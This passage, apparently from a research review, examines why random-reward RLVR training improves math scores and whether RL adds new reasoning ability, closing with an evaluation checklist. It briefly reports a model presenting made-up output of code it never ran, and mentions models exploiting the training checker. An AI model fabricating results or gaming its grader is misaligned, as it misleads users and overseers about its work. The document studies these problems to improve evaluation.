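PPO's clipping rule, which GRPO shares, can turn random credit into a consistent push. While the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one stays between 0.8 and 1.2, positive and negative credits cancel on average. Above 1.2, the rule removes upward pushes, and below 0.8 it removes downward ones. A token whose old probability was above 0.83 can't pass the upper limit, but it can fall below the lower one. Tokens that were already likely therefore get a small upward push on average, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

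Shao and colleagues found that training with random rewards improved accuracy with clipping but did not reliably improve it without clipping, although results without clipping varied widely between runs. They did not identify the mechanism in their original abstract, but in the February 2026 revision they attribute the improvement to clipping bias.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment several times and found nearly the opposite. Runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

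That calculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. The unclipped update points in random directions and largely cancels over many steps, so a much smaller update could still matter if it always pointed the same way. The repeated runs are more convincing and show that a model can improve without clipping. Their conflict with Shao and colleagues' results is a reason not to rely on a single run.

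Chen and colleagues also found that entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in both cases, so greater confidence alone can't explain the gains.

### Memorized test problems

*Contamination* means that test problems were part of a model's training data. To look for it, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each test problem and let them continue. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest exactly:

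| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. A related Qwen model, given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed the question about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power and correctly answered 7. The contrast between old and new tests is strong evidence that the Qwen models were trained on many of the older problems.

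Even if a model has memorized answers, they may not be the cause of its gains in training. To test whether they were, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions of 5 and 10 steps that no model could have seen. Because the answers had long decimals, they gave partial credit for close answers. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's performance.

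Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination was the main cause of the gains from random rewards. However, their experiment both removed contamination and changed the type of problem, and a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with long arithmetic. A better test would divide MATH-500 into problems that the model can complete from memory and problems that it can't, and compare the gains between the two groups.

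The contamination and clipping explanations are also compatible. Wu and colleagues use clipping to explain how random rewards could strengthen a memorized answer, which already has a high probability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a related hypothesis, that spurious rewards cause Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of using general reasoning.

### Model strength

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. They tested this on a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training broke down at around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when the training problems were harder.

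These results show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen and that contamination doesn't guarantee a gain. They don't rule out contamination as a cause, although Chen and colleagues claim they do. Their paper reports that the Llama model's base and teacher were both contaminated on MATH-500.

Their mathematical argument doesn't explain the gains either. For a group of $G$ responses, $n_c$ of them correct, they calculate how much credit the correct responses lose on average when random rewards replace true ones:

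$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

When rewards are random, correct responses lose all the credit that true rewards would have given them, so they receive zero on average however strong the model is. This counts against the argument that strong models lose less. The formula for the loss is also symmetric, so in a group of 16 responses the loss is 1.75 whether 2 or 14 are correct.

### Dormant habits and poor prompts

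Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program in its responses to 65% of MATH-500 problems. It had no way to run the program, so it made up the output. Its accuracy was 60.9% on responses with code and 28.0% on those without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%.

Shao and colleagues tested whether writing code caused the higher accuracy by making the untrained model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. These results fit the difference between model families well, since strengthening a model's habit of writing code helps only if code makes its answers more accurate.

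The team's follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4%, presumably in percentage points. If so, changing the prompt without any training could produce almost the whole gain that came from training with coin-flip rewards.

Wu and colleagues found a similar problem with Qwen's official chat template, the standard formatting around a user's question. The template lowered the base models' scores, and much of the apparent gain from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only restored the score it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the same concern about the starting scores in reinforcement-learning papers. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples.

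*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) provides the latest evidence. It used random rewards to train an OLMo-2 checkpoint on strings of random tokens instead of real problems. When a mathematics instruction accompanied the tokens, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after 500 steps. Training on the random tokens alone gave a sharply different result. The paper reports the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

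Random-reward training can therefore produce large gains outside the Qwen family and without the model repeating any memorized problem. The instruction probably prompts a useful way of answering, which training then reinforces. Some of the gain may come from formatting alone, because the instruction also specifies how to mark the final answer. Habits the model already had but rarely used, together with poor starting prompts, explain more of the evidence than contamination does, though contamination probably adds to the gains on MATH-500. It is less clear why random rewards push the model in a consistent direction.

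### What repeated attempts measure

Random-reward experiments show how misleading a score can be, but they don't show whether correct rewards teach new abilities. For that, researchers often use pass@k, the measure in the F-GRPO experiments. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its chance of at least one correct response in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model's score on a test is its average success rate over the problems. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

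| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 256 | Nearly 1 | 0.50 |

The trained model is nine times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it when each gets 14 attempts. The trained model is clearly better for a user who wants one answer, though the base model can still reach a solution that the trained model no longer finds.

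In practice, researchers estimate pass@k from a larger sample. If $c$ of $n$ responses are correct, the usual estimate is the chance that $k$ of them, chosen at random, include a correct one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With one correct response among ten, the estimate for $k = 5$ is 0.5.

### The case that training only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256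 fell.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but doesn't add new ones (the sharpening claim). On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. The result didn't depend much on the algorithm, since PPO, GRPO, RLOO and three others had similar scores. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature to restore the variety of its answers helped slightly, but the base model still did better.

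A comparison with distillation supports the use of pass@k. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions outperformed its base model by a wide margin at every $k$. Pass@k can therefore detect wider ability when training adds it, though here the new ability came from a stronger teacher.

Yue and colleagues' argument from *perplexity* is less convincing. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. The base model predicted the trained model's responses well, which they take to mean that it could have written them. But a response can have low perplexity even if the base model was very unlikely to produce one crucial token. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a probability of 0.001, perplexity is only about 0.7% higher than if that token were certain and the rest were unchanged. The test also covered only two problems.

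#### Narrowing is common but not inevitable

The F-GRPO experiments suggested that a model can lose rare solutions when it is trained on groups that don't contain them, but pass@256 still rose with very small groups. Yue and colleagues found that increasing the group size from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but not enough to beat the base model.

A model can also score zero in such a test on a problem that it can solve but rarely does. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256. Deployed models seldom get 256 attempts at a question, so the loss may not matter to users. It matters more for further training, because RLVR can reinforce only solutions that the policy still samples.

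#### Reliable steps can add up to a new ability

Sharpening an existing skill is harder to distinguish from adding a new one than the dispute suggests. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right with probability 0.7, and training raises this to 0.95. Its success rate rises from 3% to 60% on a 10-step problem, and from about 2 in 100 million to 8% on a 50-step problem. The base model would not solve the longer problem in any practical number of attempts, even though training only made an existing skill more reliable.

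Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment may be a small example of training that adds new ability. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model applying its accurate single-step arithmetic over more steps. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct didn't pass the same mark, and 16 attempts are few compared with the hundreds that Yue and colleagues used. Still, the result suggests that the choice of test matters, because a test can't show much new ability if the base model can already solve nearly every problem on it in 256 attempts.

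### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

A base model given many attempts can also gain credit by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The chance of at least one correct answer is 23% over 256 guesses and 64% over 1,024. A model with more varied answers gets more right by luck, which could make its reasoning look broader than it is.

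One reply to the sharpening claim is therefore to count an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. If a base model guesses an answer 1% of the time but never finds a valid argument, its ordinary pass@256 is 92%, but its score under the stricter measure is zero. Gupta and Joshi similarly argue that if the developer wants valid reasoning, a reward for a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

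Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning on problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The table gives the number of problems with at least one correct line of reasoning:

| Test | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base models' successes on these problems. But the AIME sample is too small to be conclusive, and the check doesn't show how the pass@k curves would change if a correct answer counted only when its reasoning was sound. The programming results are harder to attribute to luck because a guess rarely passes a full set of tests, though weak tests can accept a wrong program.

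Reading the reasoning takes care, because a response can look more rigorous than it is. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a program to find the distance between two points and reported its output as 10.816653826391969, although the program was never run. The formula, the number and the final answer of 3√13 were all correct.

### Longer training and new evidence

The other main reply is that the runs in these comparisons were too short. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could take a model beyond what its base model can do. Plyusov and colleagues treat the role of RLVR as an open question, and note that some studies of prolonged or carefully scaled training claim to have gone beyond the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for a curriculum, in which the developer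 plans the order of the training problems. Such claims are plausible, because early success on easier problems could help a model learn to solve harder ones. They need to be tested with the same controls for guessing, contamination and prompts as the results they challenge.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model probably already checked its own work sometimes, and RLVR made it do so much more often. Yue and colleagues tested a different base model, but when they sampled 2,048 responses on the hardest AIME 2024 questions, they found correct solutions that were already long and reflective. They also cite several studies that trace such behaviour to pretraining.

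Recent mathematical results from frontier models can't settle the dispute. A model that solves a very hard problem may have gained a new ability, but its success could be due to pretraining, distillation, RLVR, or selecting the best of many attempts. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right while developers keep their training recipes private, and they would also need access to the base model to measure what it could already do.

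### A checklist for a finished run

Small gains may be due to chance. For a model with 50% accuracy and one response per problem, the standard error is about 2 points on a 500-problem test and 9 points on a 30-problem one. Sampling more responses, as in the repeated tests in *DAPO*, doesn't measure differences between training runs. Chen and colleagues averaged their main comparison over six runs.

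If pass@1 rises while pass@256 stays the same or falls, this suggests that the model is using its existing abilities more reliably. If both rise on new problems and the reasoning is sound, there is much stronger evidence that the model has gained new abilities. Neither pattern is strong evidence until the developer has ruled out an artefact.

| Check | What to do | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
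| Several model families | Repeat the main comparison on models with different pretraining | A gain that depends on one family's habits |
| Random-reward control | Train a copy with coin-flip rewards and the same settings, and give the untrained model a good prompt | A gain that doesn't depend on correct answers |
| Problems newer than the model | Use problems published after its training data ends, or generate new ones | Memorized questions and answers |
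| Pass@k | Compare the base and trained models at several values of $k$, with the same prompt and length limit | Better reliability that hides a loss of rare solutions |
| Repeated seeds | Repeat the whole training run several times and report every result | A lucky run |
| An independent grader | Use a checker that played no part in training, and read a sample of the reasoning behind correct answers | Exploits of the training checker, lucky guesses and invalid steps |
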